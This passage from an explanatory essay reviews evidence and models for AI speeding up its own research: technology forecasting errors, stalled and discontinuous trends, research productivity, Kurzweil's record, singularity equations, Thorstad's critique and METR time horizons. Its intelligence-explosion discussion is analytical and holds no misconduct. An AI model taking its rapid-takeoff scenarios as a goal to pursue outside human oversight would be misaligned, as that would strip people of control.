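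Farmer and Lafond also measured how quickly forecasts deteriorate. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks are permanent, so they accumulate. A forecaster must also estimate the average from a limited number of past years, *m*, and the effect of any error in that estimate grows with every year of the forecast. The expected squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead is therefore roughly proportional to *τ* + *τ*²/*m*.

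With five years of past data, this expression equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is proportional to its square root, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one, and nine times as large at twenty. These are errors in the logarithm, so an error five times as large means raising the one-year error factor to the fifth power. If a one-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, a ten-year forecast is wrong by a factor of about 2.5 and a twenty-year forecast by a factor of more than 5.

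Farmer and Lafond checked the pattern on about 6,400 forecasts. Errors grew with the length of the forecast, as the model predicted, but they were larger than in the simplest version of the model because good or bad years tended to be followed by similar ones. The technologies that improved fastest were the least predictable. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but few series were long enough to test this properly.

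Longer records improve forecasts considerably. From 33 years of data, the two researchers put the chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. This is good evidence that people can extend many cost trends for a decade or two with realistic error margins, but much weaker evidence about what happens over half a century or after machines take over research.

Singh and colleagues tried to estimate how fast almost all technologies were improving. Good long-term measurements existed for only about 30 technologies, which accounted for less than 15% of US patents. Earlier work on those technologies had shown that they improved faster when their patents were more central in the patent citation network. Singh and colleagues sorted 97% of US patents into 1,757 groups, each with one function and one body of knowledge, and used centrality to estimate each group's rate of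 improvement.

The estimated improvement rates ranged from 1.9% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8% a year, for software that manages computer networks. Most of the fastest groups involved software. The method yields a single rate for each group, so it assumes exponential improvement instead of testing it. The highest estimates are among the hardest to check, because researchers have rarely measured the long-term performance of software.

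### Trends that stopped, and what replaced them

Some exponential trends have ended abruptly. A processor's clock speed, the number of basic steps it can take per second, doubled about every two years in the 1990s. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion steps per second, or 3.8 gigahertz, in 2004. Faster chips gave off too much heat, and by about 2006 growth had almost stopped. Today's fastest desktop processors reach about 6 gigahertz, but they would run at several thousand if the 1990s trend had continued.

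Transatlantic travel speeds have a similar history. AI Impacts (2015) compiled record speeds for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic, which were much the same as passenger speeds until 1957. The record rose from 106 knots in 1919 to 288 in 1945, or nearly 4% a year. Had that growth continued, passengers would now cross at about 6,500 knots. Today's airliners fly at about 500 knots, as jet airliners did in the late 1950s. Concorde flew more than twice as fast from 1976 to 2003, but no supersonic airliner has replaced it.

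The two trends ended for different reasons. Heat, an engineering barrier, ended one. Transatlantic travel stopped getting faster because few passengers would pay for the fuel and people on the ground objected to the noise. Much higher speeds were clearly possible, since missiles reached about 10,000 knots in 1957. A technology can therefore level off far below its physical limit.

Kurzweil expected a new technology to take over whenever an old one stalled. His 2001 essay traced computing through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted calculations per second per $1,000, and the curve kept rising through all the changes. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019. The end of rising clock speeds had little effect on calculations per second per $1,000, because chip designers used the extra transistors to do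 more calculations in parallel.

Other researchers have seen progress continue after a technology seemed to level off, so a slowdown in a single component or company may be only temporary. Singh and colleagues cite Clayton Christensen, who found that S-curves for individual components flattened within particular firms, and Rebecca Henderson, who saw only a temporary flattening in one method of making chips.

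But a technology does not always get a successor. Jets replaced propellers, and nothing has yet replaced jets. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) dealt with such cases by limiting his law to information technologies. He wrote that razors had gone from one blade to two and then four, but that nobody should expect this to continue exponentially. He argued that information technologies can keep improving beyond the limits of any one method because storing or processing one bit of information takes almost no matter or energy.

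This is a plausible explanation, since engineers can make a bit extremely small but cannot shrink a passenger. It also makes the law narrower than the 2001 essay's claim of exponential growth in a wide variety of technologies. That matters because a civilisation far beyond the human level would need energy, materials and transport as well as computing. Kurzweil's definition of an information technology is also rather flexible. He wrote that medicine had recently become one. If a field qualifies only once it starts to grow exponentially, no field can be a counterexample to the law.

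### Sudden jumps

Technologies can also leap ahead of their trends. For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers collected suspected jumps, chose a metric for each technology, and compared new records with a linear or exponential extension of earlier ones. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 38 trends. Ten events each clearly brought more progress than another century of the previous trend would have.

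Nuclear weapons are the most famous example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Other examples are the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a superconductor that carried electricity without resistance at over 90 degrees above absolute zero, far above the previous record.

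About a third of the trends contained such a jump. This overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. Even in this sample, large jumps accounted for only 14% of progress. The printing press, penicillin and the cotton gin, which many people think of as revolutionary, produced no clear jump of that size on the measures AI Impacts checked.

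Some jumps happened when smooth progress passed a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liner of 1909, but it could travel only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes gained speed and range for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, until one made the whole crossing in 1919 and roughly quadrupled the record. Someone tracking the progress of aeroplanes rather than ocean crossings could have predicted this jump.

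The case for a rapid transition relies on a similar threshold, the point at which machines overtake human researchers. But a threshold explains only a single jump, and the case also requires faster growth afterwards. Grace's evidence offers some support for this. The growth rate changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace described this as a quick observation that someone should check.

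One of the ten events also shows what can happen when a real trend heads towards infinity. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. By that standard the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades.

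### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

A technology can improve at a steady rate even if each improvement is harder than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. The density of transistors on chips grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. The effective number of researchers, which the paper estimates from companies' research spending, rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year.

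Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* cites findings that yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop. It also reports that research effort across the US economy has risen 20-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has slowed.

Chip companies kept Moore's law going by spending more and more on research. This partly supports Kurzweil's point that success attracts money and talent, but the extra resources only kept the growth rate constant. If the number of researchers had stopped rising, Moore's law would probably have slowed.

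Research continued to raise chip density even as research productivity fell. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so each doubling of research effort accompanied about five doublings of density. Determining whether a return of that size would let automated research speed itself up requires a mathematical model of the feedback.

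Bloom and colleagues treated equal percentage gains as equal progress, so a doubling in 2014 counts the same as a doubling in 1971. Some critics object to this measure. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls the baseline odd because the later doubling adds millions of times as many transistors to a chip. In absolute terms, the average researcher achieved far more in 2014 than in 1971. The OECD describes the choice of measure as the central issue in the dispute.

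Both calculations are correct, but they are useful for different questions. Percentages are the right measure for judging whether exponential growth will continue, but are less suitable for judging whether researchers have become worse at their jobs.

Other critics measure ideas directly. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) used records of American firms and found that, on average, firms were producing more patents for a given amount of research. However, firms' growth had declined after allowing for their patents. According to Asterisk's account of an earlier version, firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. Breakthrough patents are those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Asterisk suggests that markets have become worse at rewarding inventive firms, since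 less productive firms have gained market share.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, reports rising returns to research. It attributes weak overall growth to new ideas making rivals' technology obsolete sooner, so the gains don't last as long.

These replies are stronger for the whole economy than for chips. Companies sold the denser chips, so poor markets cannot explain why each doubling took more researchers. The census paper makes an exception for chips. A passage quoted in the Japanese blog post *研究開発の収益の上昇* (2025) describes them as an example of a narrow area that becomes "fished out" as designs approach physical limits. Patents are also an imperfect measure, because companies may file more for legal reasons without having more ideas.

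The forum post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* combines the two positions, arguing that ideas get harder to find but society gets better at finding them, and that growth depends on the balance between the two. It concludes that the second effect must usually have been stronger, because growth has accelerated over the long run. That inference is doubtful, since the evidence for smooth acceleration before modern times is weak, but the idea of a balance is useful. It also explains why the long record of chip improvement cannot show what would happen if the supply of researchers suddenly grew much faster.

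### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

Kurzweil used exponential trends to make many predictions for specific years, which other people can now check. In 2010 he reviewed the 147 predictions for 2009 that he counted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, together 86% of the total. He rated another 17 partially correct and three wrong.

Outsiders rated the same predictions much lower. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge each one. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

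Much of the gap comes from how literally people read the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as correct because people wore music players on their clothes and carried phones in their pockets. He also counted his prediction of translating telephones as essentially correct, because phone apps that translated speech became popular in December 2009.

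The percentages don't measure skill very well either. Some predictions were easy, such as that most local roads would still be conventional, and many depended on one another. The volunteers also had no comparable set of predictions by other people to assess. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself, and thought even 30% was much better than chance for predictions this specific.

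The predictions for 2019 did worse. In 2020, 34 volunteers judged 105 statements from the same book. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they judged false. These were mostly about virtual reality, including a fully convincing artificial sense of touch.

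Kurzweil regards the trends in his graphs as his most important predictions, but the audits did not test those directly. Most of the statements the volunteers judged were about products and habits. A forecaster can predict the price of computing correctly and still be wrong about how people will use it. Virtual reality, for example, needed cheap computing to become part of everyday life, but it also needed comfortable headsets, convincing artificial touch and people who wanted to use them.

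Kurzweil may also have been right about many developments but too early. Some readers of the audits suggested that his predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If he was ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should come true by 2029. If change instead takes twice as long as he expected, they should come true around 2039.

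## Mathematical models of research that speeds itself up

Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about five times for every doubling of research effort. If machines did the research, a technology with returns like that might speed up its own progress. That depends on how many extra researchers each improvement supplies and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Equations that combine these two effects can produce slowing growth, steady exponential growth, lasting acceleration or a finite-time singularity, and fairly small changes in the assumptions determine which occurs.

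### Computers that design computers

In the model that Chalmers quoted from Yudkowsky, the researchers run on the computers they are improving. Each doubling of speed therefore takes half as long as the last, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) credits this model to Ray Solomonoff.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) uses two equations. Let *c* be the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, with the human community counting as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, starting at 1, and let *R* be yearly spending on artificial scientists.

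- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*. The community grows faster when money buys more computing.
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *kc*. The percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community.

Setting *k* to 0.173 makes computing power per dollar double every four years while humans work alone, and every two years once artificial scientists equal the human community. An *R* of 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the whole human community. With *R* at 1, *c* becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. The singularity takes less than five times as long with a hundredth of the budget because most of the growth comes from the feedback rather than the money.

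Solomonoff guessed that a machine with the computing power of a brain would cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand of them would have cost $100 billion, but only $100 million forty years later if prices kept halving every four years. In his equations, spending $10 million a year from that point would lead to infinity 11 years later, around 2036. He did not believe in the infinity, and wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. But he thought the scientific community was very likely to expand a hundredfold within those 11 years.

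The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed doesn't have to double with each generation of machines. Suppose the first generation takes a year to design the next, and the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast as the first. The design times are then 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into about 1.64 years. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, the times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity. Passing ten years takes more than 12,000 generations.

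### Jones's equation

Solomonoff assumed that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and that progress never gets harder. The economist Charles Jones dropped both assumptions in a 1995 model of economic growth. If *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the amount of research labour, then

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*)

where *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated effort. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because some of them do the same work. The exponent *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

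Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *δL*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as technology advances. To keep it constant, *L*^*λ* must grow in proportion to *A*^*β*, so each doubling of research labour can sustain *λ*/*β* doublings of technology. This ratio, *r*, is the returns to research. For chips it was about 5, if density is the right measure. In Jones's model the extra researchers come from a growing population, so technology grows at a steady rate, equal to *r* times the growth rate of the research workforce.

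Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let *A* be the efficiency of their software. When *A* doubles, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers. Labour is therefore *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the amount of computing power. This is Kremer's loop between people and ideas, with computers in place of people. Substituting *CA* for *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

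If *C* stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). It rises when *λ* is greater than *β*, or equivalently when *r* is greater than 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling always takes one year.

| *λ* | *β* | *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | Infinite after |
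|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 13.9 years | 41.8 years | never |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | the same | 10 years | 20 years | never |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | 11.2 years | 14.9 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | 3.4 years | 3.4 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. With *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.5, each time *A* doubles, researchers need 78% more effort to keep up the same growth rate. The doubling supplies 100% more effort, so the growth rate rises. With *λ* at 0.4, they would need 138% more effort but still get only 100% more, so it falls.

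Growth may accelerate gradually even when *r* is above 1. When *r* is 1.2, the first thousandfold improvement takes seven and a half years instead of ten, which would be hard to distinguish from exponential growth that happened to be faster than expected. The speed also depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*, not just their ratio. If *λ* were 1.2 and *β* were 1, *r* would still be 1.2, but the formula would reach infinity after 7.7 years instead of 14.9.

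Papers on this subject do not all define *r* the same way. Ord uses it for the exponent on *A*, which is 1 + *λ* − *β*, so his *r* is 1.1 in the third row of the table and 1.5 in the fourth. The two definitions give the same threshold, because each *r* exceeds 1 exactly when *λ* exceeds *β*, but otherwise their values differ.

The model describes machines becoming cheaper to run but does not include gains in their intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But the model's only inputs are labour and computing power, so it is too optimistic if, say, slow experiments hold the researchers back.

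### Acceleration without a singularity

In Jones's equation, and any other in which the speed of progress is a power of *A*, growth either stays at or below an exponential or reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this split results from using powers. In his equation d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of *A*. Each doubling is faster than the last, but the doubling times eventually shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, the series in Moravec's model that has no finite sum. Growth is therefore double-exponential, the pattern Kurzweil claimed for computing. It eventually exceeds any exponential but has no singularity.

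The general test for a singularity is whether *A* would reach infinity in a finite time. If d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), a small gain d*A* takes time d*A*/*f*(*A*), so the total time is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) from the starting value of *A* to infinity. There is a singularity if this integral is finite, provided *f*(*A*) never falls to zero as *A* rises.

Kurzweil preferred the *A* log *A* form, partly because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord thinks the equation could hold if *A* were the number of AI researchers and they learned a little from one another, so that each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of their total number. But he accepts that this is a narrow case, and that duplicated effort or harder problems would easily stop the equation from holding. Ord's stronger argument against a singularity is about time.

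### Generation time

In Jones's equation, feedback is continuous, as though every improvement in AI instantly produced better AI researchers. But people or machines have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

A fixed generation time rules out a singularity, however much each generation improves on the last. One example is progress proportional to *A*², starting from *A* = 1. If feedback is continuous, *A* is 1/(1 − *t*) and becomes infinite after one year. If each generation takes a year, *A* gains *A*² at the end of each year and goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This growth is extremely fast, but *A* is still finite at any given date because it has grown by a finite number of steps, each of finite size.

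Ord's theorem covers loops whose length changes. A singularity occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

- infinitely many loops fit into a finite time
- capability grows beyond every limit as the number of loops increases.

Both conditions must hold for a singularity, however strongly one of them is met. Suppose the *n*th loop takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. Capability rises extremely fast, but the loop times have no finite sum, so there is no singularity. Now suppose the *n*th loop takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. Each improvement is smaller than the last, but the improvements add up to infinity and the loop times add up to about 100 years, so there is a singularity.

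A shrinking doubling time is therefore only weak evidence of a coming singularity. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If that pattern continued, capability would follow e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months. It would rise about 1,300-fold in the first year but would never become infinite.

Ord estimates that generation times can be seconds for rewriting the software around an existing model, are months for improving the main stage of a model's training, and could be decades for replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements unless the slower ones advanced too. He thinks it very unlikely that generation times could fall arbitrarily close to zero, and suggests that regulators might require leading AI companies to report theirs.

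If loops have a minimum length and each one improves capability by about the same percentage, Ord expects an explosion to have four phases.

1. Human researchers produce steady exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the research and loops get shorter, so the growth rate climbs.
3. Loops reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off, so the last part of the curve is logistic.

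An intelligence explosion might stop well below the limits of physics, at the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow. The resulting machines would be neither all-knowing nor perfectly rational.

A minimum generation time prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but progress can still be fast. Suppose each generation doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each later one is 30% shorter, down to a minimum of one month. After seven generations and about three years, capability is 128 times its starting level. It then doubles every month, growing roughly 4,000-fold a year. Without the one-month minimum, the formula would have become infinite only a few months later. For people living through it, the difference between these two paths would matter much less than how far capability could rise before reaching its limit.

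Ord similarly points out that if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring what human researchers would have achieved in a decade. His argument therefore makes a singularity less likely but leaves much of the case for a rapid transition intact.

### How the choice of measure changes the result

Equations like these need a number for AI capability, but there is no agreed way to measure it. In chess, for example, the difference between two players' Elo ratings is proportional to the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. If a program's rating rises by the same amount every year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Rating and odds are both reasonable measures of strength, so the same progress is linear or exponential depending on which is used.

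A singularity survives this kind of change, because if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, its logarithm does too. But other changes of scale can create or remove one. Suppose an AI system gets better at a routine task until it never makes a mistake. Its success rate rises from 99% to 99.9% and finally to 100%, while the average number of attempts between failures rises from 100 to 1,000 and then to infinity. The same improvement appears as a singularity only when it is measured by attempts between failures.

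Ord argues that the time horizon behaves somewhat like the measure that becomes infinite. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. An infinite time horizon would show that a system could do every task of the kind in the test, however long, but not that it could do other kinds of work. The system might still be unable to learn efficiently from a few examples. A measure of AI that rises towards infinity may therefore show only that a test is nearly solved.

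### How long it takes to recognise an acceleration

Real progress comes in jumps at irregular intervals. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of Jones's model in which ideas arrive at random, each multiplies capability by a certain factor, and new ideas arrive more often as capability rises. The threshold is the same as in the model without randomness. If *r* is above 1, capability almost certainly reaches infinity in finite time, and otherwise it never does. When it does, the model gives a range of possible dates instead of a single one.

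In their illustration, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, and capability at first doubles about every four and a half months. With *λ* above 1, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their combined output. Solomonoff expected this of machines, because the parts of one large machine could share their thoughts far more fully than human colleagues can. If each idea improves capability by 1%, the singularity comes after 16.7 months on average, and 90% of simulated dates fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each idea doubles capability, the average is 19 months and the 90% range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

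As the date approaches, the range shrinks only in proportion to the time left. If each idea doubles capability, the time left always has a 90% chance of being between about two and seven times the current doubling time. In this model, people who needed a year to prepare and wanted a 95% chance of finishing in time would have to start while the doubling time was still at least about five and a half months.

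Li and colleagues then asked how many ideas an observer must see to tell this process apart from a steady exponential, with a 5% risk of error either way.

| Effect of each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until then | Rise in capability by then | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% improvement | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6-fold | 10.1 months |
| 10% improvement | 30 | 11.4 months | 17-fold | 5.6 months |
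| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 512-fold | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold improvement | 5 | 24.9 months | 100,000-fold | about 8 days |

When ideas are large, the observer gets less warning because few of them arrive before most of the growth has happened. The observer's task in this test is also easier than a real one, because the observer knows the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be, sees every idea as it arrives, and has to decide only once. Outsiders see finished products and published papers, often after a delay, and would need longer. But they may have evidence that the model ignores, such as company records of how much research AI already does. The table shows that growth statistics alone could fail to give a useful warning, but the months in it are not forecasts, and nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research.

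Li and colleagues also ran the same model with *r* varying over a plausible range instead of fixed. Among the cases where *r* exceeded 1, half of the singularities came within about 17 months, but 7% took more than ten years. The average wait was infinite, because the wait grows without limit as *r* approaches 1. Evidence that *r* is above 1 therefore puts almost no limit on how long an explosion could take.

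In a separate calculation, they confirmed Ord's conclusion that the singularity disappears if new ideas start helping research only after a fixed delay, however short. With a three-month delay and their illustrative values, growth still approaches a double exponential, in which the number of doublings so far itself doubles about every six months.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth of this kind would last long enough to matter. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has shown that self-improving machines would then quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He considers that claim extraordinary, so he thinks it needs correspondingly strong evidence. He also gives four other reasons for doubt: ideas get harder to find, a single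 bottleneck can slow a whole process, physical limits eventually stop growth, and intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

In Jones's equation, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the number of researchers then grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Thorstad warns that even a small decline in research productivity, compounded over many rounds of self-improvement, would slow growth greatly, but this argument leaves out the compounding growth in researchers. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't show that they are getting harder fast enough to bring *r* below 1 and block acceleration. Thorstad's demand for proof that growth would continue over many orders of magnitude is better supported. The equation assumes that *λ* and *β* stay the same however advanced the technology becomes, and Ord agrees that measurements over a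 limited range cannot show whether they will.

Thorstad mainly criticises the arguments of Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing was only modestly better at design, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that the comparison confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer without inventing a computer. Both criticisms are right, and they leave Chalmers's thesis with little direct support.

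In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calculated a system's rate of improvement by dividing the effort put into improving it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. In one scenario, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom based the scenario on Moore's law, supposing that a roughly constant effort could double a system's capacity every 18 months. Thorstad objects that chip research needed 18 times as much effort by 2014 as in 1971, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

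Thorstad is right that effort was not constant, but his conclusion does not follow for chips. Bostrom defined recalcitrance per unit of improvement, not per percentage point. Chip density rose about a millionfold while effort rose 18-fold, so the effort behind each additional transistor fell by a factor of tens of thousands. This fall is a little smaller than Bostrom assumed, but it would still produce a singularity in his model if machines supplied the effort in proportion to their capability. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore has to rest on his separate claim that machines have not become more intelligent in proportion to their hardware.

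Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling to support that claim. In each field, exponential increases in computing power had brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

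Ord's point about measures weakens the evidence from games. A linear rise in Elo ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, so chess and Go do not show that ability grows slowly. The evidence from weather forecasts is harder to dismiss. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a performance measure that has grown exponentially. Researchers have since found that time horizons have, though this measure has the weakness Ord describes. In any case, the basic model needs only more researchers of the same quality, which more computing power or more efficient software could provide. It does not require intelligence to grow in proportion to computing power.

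A more serious problem is that the model has no bottlenecks. If nine tenths of the work in a process became instantaneous and the rest could not be sped up, the process would run only ten times as fast. That would prevent a singularity but still fit a decade of research into a year. If half the work could not be sped up, the process would run at most twice as fast, and little of the case for a rapid transition would remain. The outcome depends on how much of AI research consists of steps that machines cannot shorten, such as long training runs and the construction of chip factories.

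Davidson and a co-author replied to Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also use machine learning data to argue that strong growth is plausible. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position, concluding that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities quickly in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad's arguments are much weaker against these moderate claims, because most of his objections concern growth that continues over many orders of magnitude.

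*Rebooting the singularity* assumes that doubling effective computing power doubles the amount of research labour that AI systems supply. One reader objected that human colleagues bring different ideas and training, whereas copies of one AI system are identical. Davidson's co-author replied that copies of an excellent engineer could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring people must eventually accept less able ones. The reader accepted this for a few copies, but thought that a company staffed entirely by copies would become a "groupthink factory" because they would all share the same blind spots.

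In Jones's equation, this disagreement can determine whether progress accelerates. If useful research labour grows only as the number of copies raised to the power *γ*, the returns to research, *r*, fall from *λ*/*β* to *γλ*/*β*. A *γ* of 0.8 would reduce an *r* of 1.2 to 0.96, so each doubling would take slightly longer than the last instead of slightly less time. The same *γ* would reduce an *r* of 2 to 1.6, and progress would still accelerate.

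## Measurements of AI progress and of AI's part in producing it

If AI is speeding up its own development, the effect should appear first inside the companies that build it. By November 2026 there was fairly good evidence of this at Anthropic, which was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as before. Outside investigators attributed most of the speedup to AI. This doesn't show whether the speedup will lead to further ones, because a company that gets a single lasting boost from useful software would at first look much like one at the start of an intelligence explosion.

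### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. The paper is by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests leading AI models. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to use an expert's estimate instead.
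2. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it act on a computer, attempts each task six times.
3. Researchers fit a logistic curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises.
4. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

If *t* is the human time and *h* the horizon at 50% success, the curve has the form 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Success often falls gradually. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, but Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a horizon of only about one hour at 80% success.

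The two hours in a two-hour horizon is the time people take to do the tasks. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they can do. The model's 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not its success rate on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who already knows the code.

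The first results showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend.

| Period | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Original set | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023–2025 | Original set | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| 2023–2025 | Enlarged set | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
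| 2024–2025 | Original set | 109 days | 10-fold |
| 2024–2025 | Enlarged set | 89 days | 17-fold |

Part of the speed-up came from the new tasks. They lowered the estimates for two old versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. But progress on the original tasks was also faster from 2024 onward.

A single change of pace around 2024 is weaker evidence for super-exponential growth than doubling times that keep shrinking. The change may also have had little to do with AI doing research. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes on practice tasks. Companies could increase spending on this method very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning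 used a large share of computing power.

### Why the measure fails above 16 hours

Time horizons can no longer show whether that slowdown happened. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The longest task takes about 30 hours. Researchers can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if it fails plenty of tasks, and the best models fail too few.

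Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached this point. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, it solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and the 95% interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

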